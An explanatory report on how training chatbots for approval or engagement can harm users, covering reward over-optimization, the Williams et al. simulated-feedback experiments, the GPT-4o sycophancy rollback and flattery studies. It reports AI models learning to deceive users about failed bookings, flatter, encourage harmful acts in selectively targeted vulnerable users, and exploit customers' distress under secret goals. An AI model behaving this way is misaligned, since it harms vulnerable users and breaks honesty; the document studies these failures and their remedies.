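The company therefore trained Ash on the mixture and tested it on real users for three weeks, with about 6,700 people in each group. The share who returned on day seven rose by 2.6 percentage points, and users also expressed more insight and positive feeling. Zhu and colleagues cite other research on Ash in which people who used it more had larger improvements in depression scores. This suggests that engagement and benefit can increase together, although people who are getting better may also be more willing to keep using Ash.

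### When choosing by approval helps users

Selecting replies for approval or engagement can be good for users even if the signal is a poor guide to benefit. The calculation is the same for either signal, so "approval" here stands for whatever the developer selects on. Suppose that a chatbot writes *N* replies to the same message, and that each has some approval and some benefit. Measure both in standard deviations from the average reply, and let *ρ* be the correlation between them. If the relationship is linear, a reply with approval *a* has an expected benefit of *ρa*. The reply with the highest approval therefore has

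expected benefit = *ρ* × (expected maximum of *N* draws of approval).

If approval follows a normal distribution, the expected maximum is about 1.03 standard deviations above the mean for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16 and 2.34 for 64. If the correlation *ρ* between approval and benefit is 0.3, best-of-4 selection raises expected benefit by 0.31 standard deviations and best-of-64 by 0.70. A weaker correlation reduces the gain, but there is still a gain as long as *ρ* is positive.

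The relevant correlation is between how likely a reply is to keep someone talking and how much it helps them, measured across different replies to the same person at the same moment. The research on Ash compares different people instead. People who talk to Ash more could benefit more overall, even if the reply most likely to keep someone talking in a given conversation is not the one that would help most. None of these companies has reported the correlation across replies.

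### A worked example with invented numbers

A chatbot can also improve and still be a trap, because whether it is a trap depends on how it compares with the available alternative. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a companion with warmth *x* has an approval of *x* and a benefit of *x* − ½*x*², while human company has an approval of 1.5 and a benefit of 0.4. People choose whichever has the higher approval, and choose each equally often if the two are tied.

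| Companion's warmth and approval | Companion's benefit | Compared with human company |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | Better, but less preferred |
| 1.2 | 0.48 | Better, but less preferred |
| 1.5 | 0.375 | Worse and equally preferred: an equal-preference trap |
| 1.6 | 0.32 | Worse and preferred: a severe trap |

The companion is most beneficial at a warmth of 1. Extra warmth beyond that reduces the benefit, perhaps because the companion stops disagreeing with anything. At 1.2 it is an undervalued resource. The benefit keeps falling from 1.0 to 1.6, but a developer who looks only at approval sees steady improvement.

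The table applies the ecologists' conditions for a trap, but benefit replaces fitness, and approval determines which option people choose. Selection can therefore create a trap if it makes the companion as attractive as human company when the companion is less beneficial. It can also create one after people have switched to the companion. If human company had an approval of only 1.2, people would switch while the companion was still better for them, and it would become a trap only when its warmth passed about 1.45. The change would not show in their choices, because they would already prefer the companion.

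The curve in the benefit determines what happens if selection continues. If the companion's benefit were 0.2*x* instead, there would be a trap between 1.5 and 2, but above 2 the companion would be at least as good as human company and the trap would disappear. With the curved benefit, more selection only makes the trap worse.

None of this applies to someone with no human company. If being alone scores zero for both approval and benefit, even a companion with a warmth of 1.6 is an improvement, though a smaller one than a companion with a warmth of 1 would be. Training may also make the same chatbot behave differently with vulnerable people.

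### Over-optimized reward models

Research on reward models gives some reason to take the curved benefit seriously. In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When they selected replies by a smaller model's score, the large model's score rose at first, but under stronger selection it often levelled off or fell. For best-of-*N* selection, it roughly followed

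*d*(*α* − *βd*),

where *d* measures how far selection has moved the replies from the chatbot's usual ones, and *α* and *β* are constants. The benefit in the invented example has the same form, with *α* = 1 and *β* = ½. The resemblance doesn't show that real companions have such a curve, but it does show that a signal can be a good guide under weak selection and a bad one under strong selection. Best-of-*N* selection is fairly weak by this measure, with *d* about 0.8 for *N* = 4 and 1.8 for *N* = 64. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit.

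Meta over-optimized its characters against a reward model in a live product. Before releasing version 12, it compared the new replies with the previous version's on messages from users. The reward model scored the new replies higher 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for most successful versions. On messages from Meta's own testers, the figure was 43.7%. In the live test, active users used the characters 2.9% less. The model had also begun to use far too many emojis. Nie and colleagues concluded that it had learned to exploit errors in the reward model, and they now treat a figure above 65% as a warning.

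In a Slingshot AI simulation, one training method left the company's chatbot, Ash, repeating a single filler word. A separate model still predicted that 7 percentage points more users would return.

Some of the errors come from how people give feedback. Nie and colleagues found that users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common, so a model trained on these reactions learns to favour flattery. OpenAI had already had this problem with ChatGPT. A habit can also grow without direct reward. Meta removed emojis from the text that the reward model scored, but the chatbot's emoji use still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 per reply during training, because it copied and amplified the style of earlier messages.

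Meta's reward model score stopped predicting engagement. The company found the mistake because use fell within a week, and correcting it made the company better at raising engagement. In an evolutionary trap, engagement itself would stop predicting benefit to users. That is much harder for a company to notice, because a version that raised engagement while making people lonelier would have passed the same test.

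Chai had already put large groups of new users on different versions of the chatbot for 30 days, which was most of what it needed to check for this. It could have asked some of them about their loneliness and their contact with friends at the start and end. Questionnaires burden users, and the people who drop out may differ from those who stay, which is why Zhu and colleagues did not use depression scores as an outcome. But a company could survey a random sample from each group and follow up with those who had left the app, which would cost little compared with training another model.

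## A chatbot trained on simulated users' thumbs-up ratings

Chai and Meta judged their chatbots by averages over large groups of users, and an average can improve while the chatbot treats a few people badly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on approval can produce this pattern. They trained small language models on ratings from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful replies, then compared how the models treated different users. The models are much less capable than today's best, but later studies have tested several parts of the result.

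### The training loop

The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters and some safety training. In most settings, another copy of the same model played the user. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The chatbot held 160 conversations, each starting from a different situation.
2. The simulated user rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers labelled the top sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down, which made ten of each, and discarded the rest.
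4. They trained the chatbot to make replies like the first ten more likely and replies like the last ten less likely, and started again with the new version.

They continued until the ratings stopped rising. Each rating was an average over the scores that the simulated user might have given, weighted by their probabilities:

rating = 1 × *P*(1) + 2 × *P*(2) + … + 10 × *P*(10).

The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, suits thumbs-up data because it can learn from single replies labelled good or bad. More common methods need people to compare two replies to the same message. A company could run the same loop on real users by releasing a version, collecting its ratings and retraining. Unlike Chai's best-of-*N* selection, the loop changes the chatbot itself, so a reply that was very rare at first can become common.

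### What the chatbot learned

In the first experiments, every simulated user gave feedback that rewarded bad behaviour.

| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as to drink or steal | To encourage the wish and leave out the consequences |
| Bookings | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To say that it had succeeded, or to put the user off booking |
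| Advice on actions | A good experience after the user tried something harmful | To play down the risks so that the user would try it |
| Politics | Agreement with the user's views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained chatbot called the plan "clever" and explained how to keep colleagues from noticing.

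Parts of the experiment are contrived. The booking tool always failed, and users who took the harmful action always enjoyed it. Williams and colleagues say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible situations, not to estimate how common it is.

### When only 2% of users reward bad advice

In the therapy setting, users are least likely to all reward bad advice, because many people who want to stop drinking would be grateful for an honest answer. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the simulated users into "gameable" users, who gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged them to do something harmful, and others who preferred good advice. The chatbot also received a short profile of each user, much as a companion with a memory would. The profiles of gameable users included traits such as relying too much on the chatbot.

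Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. When two user profiles differed only in character traits, it encouraged the gullible user and advised the independent one properly.

A short calculation shows why the chatbot had to tell users apart. Suppose that bad advice raises the rating by *g* if the user is gameable and lowers it by *l* if not, and let *p* be the probability that the user is gameable, given everything the chatbot can see. Bad advice raises the expected rating when

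*pg* > (1 − *p*)*l*.

With no clues about the user, *p* is 0.02, so the gain would have to be more than 49 times the loss. If the profile reveals that the user is gameable, *p* is close to 1 and almost any gain is enough. Gameable users are rare but can still affect the training, because the loop learns from conversations with extreme ratings. A random 160 conversations would include only about three with gameable users, but one very high rating can put a conversation in the top ten.

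Follow-up experiments, in which half of the users were gameable, varied the clues that distinguished them. Without profiles, the chatbot could still identify gameable users from what they wrote, although it needed two exchanges when the signs were subtle. When both groups opened with identical messages, it had to rely on the rest of the conversation and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

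In another version, the only clue to which users were gameable was that they liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to use this clue faster than it had learned to look for gullibility, perhaps because descriptions of users as gullible had made it more careful at first. Evidently it could use any feature that predicted the ratings, without understanding what makes a person vulnerable.

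### Why average scores and standard tests missed it

If a fraction *q* of users are gameable, the average rate of harmful replies is

*q* × (rate for gameable users) + (1 − *q*) × (rate for everyone else).

With *q* at 0.02, a chatbot that harmed every gameable user and nobody else would have an average harm rate of 2%. Someone who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would typically find two bad ones.

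Williams and colleagues also ran two standard tests of sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of the truth or the users' interests. One checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a different one. The other checks whether it praises a poem, argument or mathematical solution more when the user claims to like it. A third test measured toxic language. The chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as it had before training. None of the tests describes a vulnerable user, so nothing in them prompted the chatbot to behave differently.

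Targeting can't be the whole explanation, because chatbots trained only on gameable users often had nearly normal scores too. Overpraising a poem is a different behaviour from encouraging someone to relapse. Tests closer to the training situations would have been more revealing, since some of the harmful behaviour carried over to new settings, as when the chatbot trained to give advice on actions also lied about bookings. But an outside tester would find it hard to write such tests without knowing what kinds of conversation the developer had used.

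### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing in safety data, which were existing sets of replies that people had judged for helpfulness or harm. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. They did improve scores on the standard tests, which made the chatbot's safety appear to have improved more than it had.

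They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of this filter:

- The judge simply decided whether the chatbot's behaviour was harmful.
- The judge made the same decision using a list of written principles.
- The judge scored harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers removed anything above 2.
- The researchers used the conversations that the judge rejected as thumbs-down examples.

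Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was best in every setting, and using the last two together didn't give the benefits of both. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge missed much of this, even though its input showed that the booking had failed and its instructions gave hiding errors as an example of deception.

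The filter failed differently in the therapy and politics settings, where it caught most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that remained.

A later experiment had more success with a combination of remedies. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters to persuade a simulated juror to convict, using evidence from historical London trials. When they rewarded only the change in the juror's belief, the models went from making about one invented claim per trial to a stubborn juror to making more than six. Guidance on acceptable tactics, a few honest examples and penalties for dishonest tactics together gave the best balance between persuasion and honesty. Because these models were rewarded for persuasion, it is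 uncertain whether the combination would work for a chatbot trained on approval.

### A different cue for each person

An asphalt road looks much the same to every mayfly, and it can't change to attract the ones that presumably respond to it less strongly. A personalized companion, however, can adapt to each user, for example by being gentle with one and argumentative with another. Suppose *R*ᵢ(*x*) is person *i*'s response to a cue *x*. A fixed copy offers everyone the same *x*, while a perfectly personalized one offers each person the *x* that makes *R*ᵢ(*x*) largest. Each person then responds at least as strongly as they would to the shared cue, and most people respond more strongly. The Galápagos goat managers did something like this by hand when they prepared special females to lure the wariest males.

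Personalization can also protect people by confining harm to a small group. In the 2% experiment, most users rewarded good advice and received it. But personalization made the harm possible. A chatbot that couldn't distinguish between users would probably have given everyone good advice, because harming the gameable users would have lost it too many ratings from the rest.

This makes a trap harder to find. A study could find that a companion benefits its users on average even if a few of them prefer it to human company that would do them more good. Researchers would have to look at susceptible users separately, and may not know how to identify them. If the companion had learned to respond differently to users with a trait as arbitrary as a favourite colour, dividing users by age or loneliness might not reveal it. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that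 makes a model misbehave, but this one can arise without anyone planting it deliberately.

The experiment shows that training on approval can make a chatbot more attractive to some users by making its advice worse. It doesn't itself demonstrate a trap, because the simulated users had no other company to choose.

### Larger models and real people

Williams and colleagues found similar harmful behaviour when they trained Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. A more systematic follow-up, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026), adapted three of the settings for 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and made half of the users gameable. It measured how much more harmfully each model treated gameable users than other users. In the therapy setting, this gap was smaller in larger models (correlation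 −0.84). In the advice and politics settings, the gap was larger in larger models (correlations 0.81 and 0.72).

The difference seems to depend on which clues the models are given. Larger models responded more cautiously than smaller ones when told that they were therapists and that a user was vulnerable, but they were also better at noticing and exploiting an approval-seeking tone. When Eshuijs and colleagues presented the advice chatbot as a therapist, larger models were no longer worse than smaller ones. A companion presented as a friend or lover may lack this protection.

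Safety training mattered more than size in the therapy setting, where two 7-billion-parameter models without it did about as badly as the smallest chatbots. The training method may matter too. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, so a model could learn only from replies it already gave fairly often. The original experiment picked the extremes from many conversations, so rare harmful replies were more likely to be used in training.

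In a related simulation, *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that a model became less honest even when only 10% of users were biased. This supports the claim that a minority's feedback can do damage, but the study measured the model's honesty in general, not whether it treated the biased users differently.

Newer models can exploit a person's weakness without special training when doing so serves a goal they have been given. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models secret instructions to steer customers towards an option they would not normally recommend. Twelve used customers' distress or money troubles to do so. Across the nine open models, such exploitation was 6.7 percentage points more common when customers mentioned distress than when they said they were calm, and mentioning money trouble raised it by 10.4 points.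 Having nobody to talk to made no difference. GPT-6.1-sol, one of the newest models tested, promoted the secret option in at most 2.1% of its replies, so this behaviour is not inevitable in capable models.

Meta has tested training on real users' approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model partly to earn heart emojis, which users gave to about one message in 1,000. They also rewarded it separately for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version trained most strongly for hearts earned 28% more of them than the ordinary version, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. A milder version earned 9.7% more hearts, and its helpfulness score fell by 4%.

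The strongly trained version also began saying goodbye when nobody was leaving, because users often give hearts, which work like thumbs-ups, at the end of a conversation. It asked about half as many follow-up questions as the ordinary version. Chai's training for longer conversations would reward almost the opposite behavior. The experiment confirms that real approval can be a misleading reward, but Han and colleagues did not test whether the chatbot targeted vulnerable users with different replies.

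The simulations also assume that some people approve of replies that may harm them, and there is now evidence for this from real ratings. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for replies that might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements on the user's behalf or take over personal decisions. Interactions with a moderate or severe risk of this received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were much lower when users had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret, which suggests that people penalize harm once they notice it.

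These ratings come from people who chose to give them, and they don't show how the same people would have rated a better reply. Severe cases also seem to be rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, Sharma and colleagues found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in fewer than one in 1,000, and signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300.

Companies rarely train on thumbs-up ratings alone, and a broader reward may be less harmful. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used it to choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 messages written to invite risky answers. Choosing from more replies barely changed how often the selected reply was risky. The broader reward avoided the clear push towards harm seen in the simulations, but it didn't correct the existing risky behaviour.

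## GPT-4o: flattery, the 2025 rollback and attempts to fix the training signal

A reward that combines several signals can still produce flattery if they are poorly balanced. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered people so heavily. Much of what is known about the training comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

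### The April 2025 update

OpenAI uses reinforcement learning in the final stage of training its chat models. The model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether people like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy before the 2025 rollback.

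The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, changed the model's memory and brought in newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

The arithmetic can be put in a simplified form. Suppose that flattery raises a reply's score on user feedback by *a* and lowers its score on the main signal by *b*, and that the signals have weights *w*(user) and *w*(main). Flattery pays when

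*w*(user) × *a* > *w*(main) × *b*.

If *b* is twice *a*, flattery increases the total reward once user feedback has more than twice the weight of the main signal. The main signal's penalty for flattery is unchanged, but the reward from user feedback now outweighs it.

ChatGPT sometimes shows users two replies and asks which they prefer. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o on these choices, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in ziyunli's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. Early versions that relied heavily on them were hardly better at science or reasoning in the company's own tests. They may have been better at conversation, which those tests did not cover.

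Before its release, the April update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small group of people who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some of the staff who test models by talking to them reported that it felt slightly off.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had tested a handful of candidate versions on users. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The article doesn't say how large the gain was. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated people in over-the-top language.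 OpenAI released it anyway and later called that decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. People complained immediately. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

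People liked HH in the A/B test but hated it a few days later. The people who complained may have been untypical, or flattery may please someone in a single reply but annoy them when every reply contains it. OpenAI leaned towards the second explanation in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. The company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A short test would miss a change in appeal that takes weeks to develop.

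Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known as GG, to keep its gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG was one of the last couple of updates, which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had just called too sycophantic, so the rollback did not restore a neutral model. GG again became the default model for hundreds of millions of people.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. In some of the conversations they describe, the chatbot very plausibly contributed to the crisis. But ChatGPT has so many users that some would have had a crisis anyway, so we can't tell from the count how many crises flattery caused.

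### Withdrawal and protest

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusions. Some people found it cold and said they felt as if they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed nearly 1,500 posts on X from the week it was unavailable. A third of the posts described GPT-4o as more than a tool and 22% as a companion, according to IANS's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion as OpenAI retires GPT-4o* (2026).

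OpenAI's second withdrawal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT was not reversed. OpenAI (2026) announced it on 29 January 2026, and it took effect on 13 February. Business, enterprise and education customers could use the model inside their own custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers could still reach it through the API, which lets other software use OpenAI's models. IANS reported that API access would also end in February, but OpenAI's pages contradict that. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the date the model leaves the API.

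OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o because newer models offered adjustable warmth and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by To Vima, reports that officials also said in internal meetings that they had found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move people to safer models.

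Some users tried to keep GPT-4o. Shortly before the withdrawal, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, described people making their own substitutes. Eight months after the withdrawal, the campaign was still going, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). One campaigner had just proposed that OpenAI publish the finished model for anyone to run, but not the data or methods used to make it.

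The 0.1% figure is weak evidence about preference. Only paying users could choose GPT-4o by then, and they had to select it in place of the default, so the figure is closer to a population density than to a measure of choice between equally accessible options. The protests are better evidence, because Robertson and Hutto accept a refusal to leave a site as a sign of preference in birds, and the protesters refused to leave GPT-4o although a newer model with a friendly setting was available. The Guardian reported that users could copy their companion's memories and quirks to other companies' models, but that these users said nothing compared to the original.

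Habit may explain part of this, since people may become attached to whichever model they are used to, flattering or not. When OpenAI set a retirement date for another model, GPT-5.6, in November 2026, its users also protested that the replacement was inferior (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*).

The protests also don't show that GPT-4o was bad for the people who wanted it. OODA Loop's *Inside OpenAI’s Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved* quotes the story of Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old in Arizona who says the model talked him out of a suicide attempt. He also says it helped him manage chronic pain and inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents. If that is right, the model increased his contact with other people. His account deserves the same weight as an individual account of harm and has the same weakness, since nobody can know what would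 have happened without the chatbot.

### Experiments on flattering advice

Controlled experiments can separate the effect of flattery from other influences in a person's life. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the largest set so far on personal advice in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, endorsed what a person had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did.

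They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. The researchers picked only posts on which the voters had blamed the writer, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The comparison with human voters is harsh because this selection made the human figure zero. Some of the flattery was hard to recognize. In an example from Stanford University (2026), a person had pretended to a girlfriend to be unemployed for two years. The model called this unconventional but attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

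Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

- **Written replies.** 804 people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum. In each, the voters had blamed the writer but GPT-4o had not. Participants read either GPT-4o's supportive reply or a version that blamed them, in a warm or a machine-like style.
- **Human or AI label.** 801 people did much the same, but the researchers told half of them that the reply came from a person. A model had written all the replies.
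- **Live chat.** 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight exchanges.

For the live chat, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Both instructions appear in the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The table shows the estimated effect of flattery compared with criticism, in points on a seven-point scale.

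| Participant's rating | Written replies | Human or AI label | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| I am willing to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| The reply was of high quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| I would come back for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Willingness to repair covered apologizing, taking steps to improve the situation, and changing one's own behaviour. In the live chat, it was about 10% lower after flattery. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the quarrel. An apology or admission of fault appeared in 75% of messages written after a critical reply, compared with 50% of those written after a flattering one.

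Flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view, which may be part of the explanation. Participants also seem not to have noticed the flattery, and users can't penalize flattery with a thumbs-down unless they recognize it. Participants described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one, and those who thought their chatbot more objective were more strongly affected.

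The experiment with labels bears most directly on companions. People rated the same reply 0.64 points higher for quality, and were 0.67 points more willing to return, when they thought a human had written it. But companions and friends don't give the same replies. If the effects of flattery and of the label add, a flattering chatbot would score about 0.3 points higher than a frank person on both willingness to return (0.96 − 0.67) and quality, but 0.4 points lower on moral trust. These rough estimates have wide margins of error, but they suggest that flattery could cancel people's initial preference for human advice, and perhaps reverse it.

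The results are a poor measure of harm for several reasons. The study compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval, which makes a neutral condition hard to build. In the live chat, the researchers looked for ambiguous disputes and had no outside judgement of who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologize. Everyone answered straight after the conversation, so the researchers don't know whether the quarrels lasted longer.

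It is also debatable which humans a chatbot should be compared with. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised questions about method in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (Meng, 2026). In their response, Cheng and colleagues agreed that any single human baseline is imperfect. They had used strangers with no stake in the quarrel, and consider it an open question whether people close to the advice-seeker would differ more or less from the models. The relevant comparison for a companion chatbot is a friend, and friends also often take our side.

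Flattery therefore meets the criteria for a trap only in part. The preference is fairly well supported. People rated flattering replies higher and said they would come back, and OpenAI's users did come back to HH more often. However, each participant saw only one kind of reply, so the experiments measured approval rather than choice. The evidence on whether flattery benefits people is thinner. Someone who won't repair a quarrel may well lose a friend, but the experiments measured willingness to repair rather than contact with other people, and they did not measure wellbeing or loneliness. They also compared only two chatbots, so they support the claim that people favour the one that leaves them less inclined to make peace, but not that people would favour it over a friend.

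### Training on simulated hindsight

If the problem is that people rate a reply before they know its consequences, one remedy is to show them the consequences first. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) developed reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (*RLHS*), which does this in training by simulating the consequences instead of waiting for real events.

They start from what a person actually gets after taking advice. If *r*ₜ is how good things are for the person at step *t*, the total value is

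*U* = *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …,

where *γ* is a number that can give later steps less weight. Someone who rates a conversation as it ends can only estimate *U* from what they now believe, and the chatbot has just influenced those beliefs. It can therefore earn a higher rating by giving better advice or by making the person too optimistic. If a simulator predicts the outcome without seeing the chatbot's claims, optimism alone gains nothing. The simulator may be wrong, but the chatbot can't make it wrong in its own favour.

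The main test was a simulated shop:

1. A chatbot discussed three products with a simulated customer. The chatbot could see a table of their features, and the customer could not.
2. The customer chose one of the products or bought nothing.
3. The simulator revealed whether the product met the customer's requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution.
4. The customer compared two such conversations and picked the better one.
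5. The researchers trained the chatbot to behave more like it did in the preferred conversations.

Ordinary training on immediate feedback leaves out step 3. The chatbots were Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and a 70-billion-parameter model served as both the customer and the simulator. Liang and colleagues scored the real value of each conversation as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product failed the requirement. If the product met the requirement, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

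When the chatbot was trained on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily while real value fell below zero, and the chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Satisfaction and real value both rose when the feedback was given in hindsight.

Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 real people, who rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then keep the product or return it.

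| Outcome | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally at the end of the conversation, so a company that collected ratings only then would have seen no reason to prefer the honest one. This is the clearest demonstration so far that changing when people give feedback can correct what the training rewards.

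The improvement carried over much less to sycophancy in general. On one standard measure, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the model trained on immediate feedback scored 0.700 and the model trained on hindsight scored 0.667. Companionship involves many long-term causes and effects, and Liang and colleagues caution that a simple simulation may not capture such effects.

A shopper finds out that a television isn't 8K by reading the label, but a woman whose companion persuades her that her sister was to blame for a quarrel may never find out what would have happened if she had phoned her sister. If asked a month later, she might still approve of the advice because it shaped how she remembers the quarrel. To correct for this, a simulator would have to predict the result of the call and show her that too. It would also have to model how the conversation with the companion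 affected her mood and habits, which are part of the outcome for a companion. The researchers could leave the chatbot's claims out of the shopping simulation because saying that a television is 8K doesn't change the television.

Training on real outcomes doesn't require a simulator, but real outcomes are hard to learn from. A questionnaire after a month might show that someone is lonelier, but not which of several hundred replies contributed. Slingshot AI's mixture of 26 predicted behaviours is one compromise. Each behaviour can be observed within days, but they are all still signs of benefit from inside the app. Slow outcomes are easier to use for choosing between finished versions of a chatbot, because this doesn't require tracing them to particular replies.

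### What OpenAI changed and what it counts

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. That would help with flattery that people come to regret, but satisfaction measured even a year later is still a measure of approval. The company also said it would test for sycophancy before each release and block a release over a model's personality even when A/B results were good. Sycophancy tests can catch a model that flatters everyone, as HH did, but they could miss one that targets only a few susceptible people, as standard tests did in simulations by Williams and colleagues.

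OpenAI has also tried to measure emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on the chatbot for support. After GPT-5 came out, the company's safety team analysed a sample of conversations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that 0.15% of users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so these shares correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

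A count like this is useful for comparing versions of a model and could reveal a sudden increase that doesn't show up in average ratings. But it covers only what people write, so it would miss someone who has stopped seeing friends and never mentions it, and might include someone with a full social life who writes affectionately to ChatGPT. It also can't show whether attachment made people lonelier or lonely people became attached. To find out, OpenAI would have to ask people about their lives, as it did in an earlier study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

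Commercial pressure has continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to four employees. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI says it tracks whether people return because this shows that they find ChatGPT useful. That is often true, but the same measure had favoured HH.

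### The case for letting adults choose

In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, the companion app Replika was using one of OpenAI's models, and many of its users were falling in love with their chatbots. Some OpenAI employees thought this was too risky, while others argued that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in 2026, it described its approach as "treating adults like adults" and pointed to settings that let people adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm.

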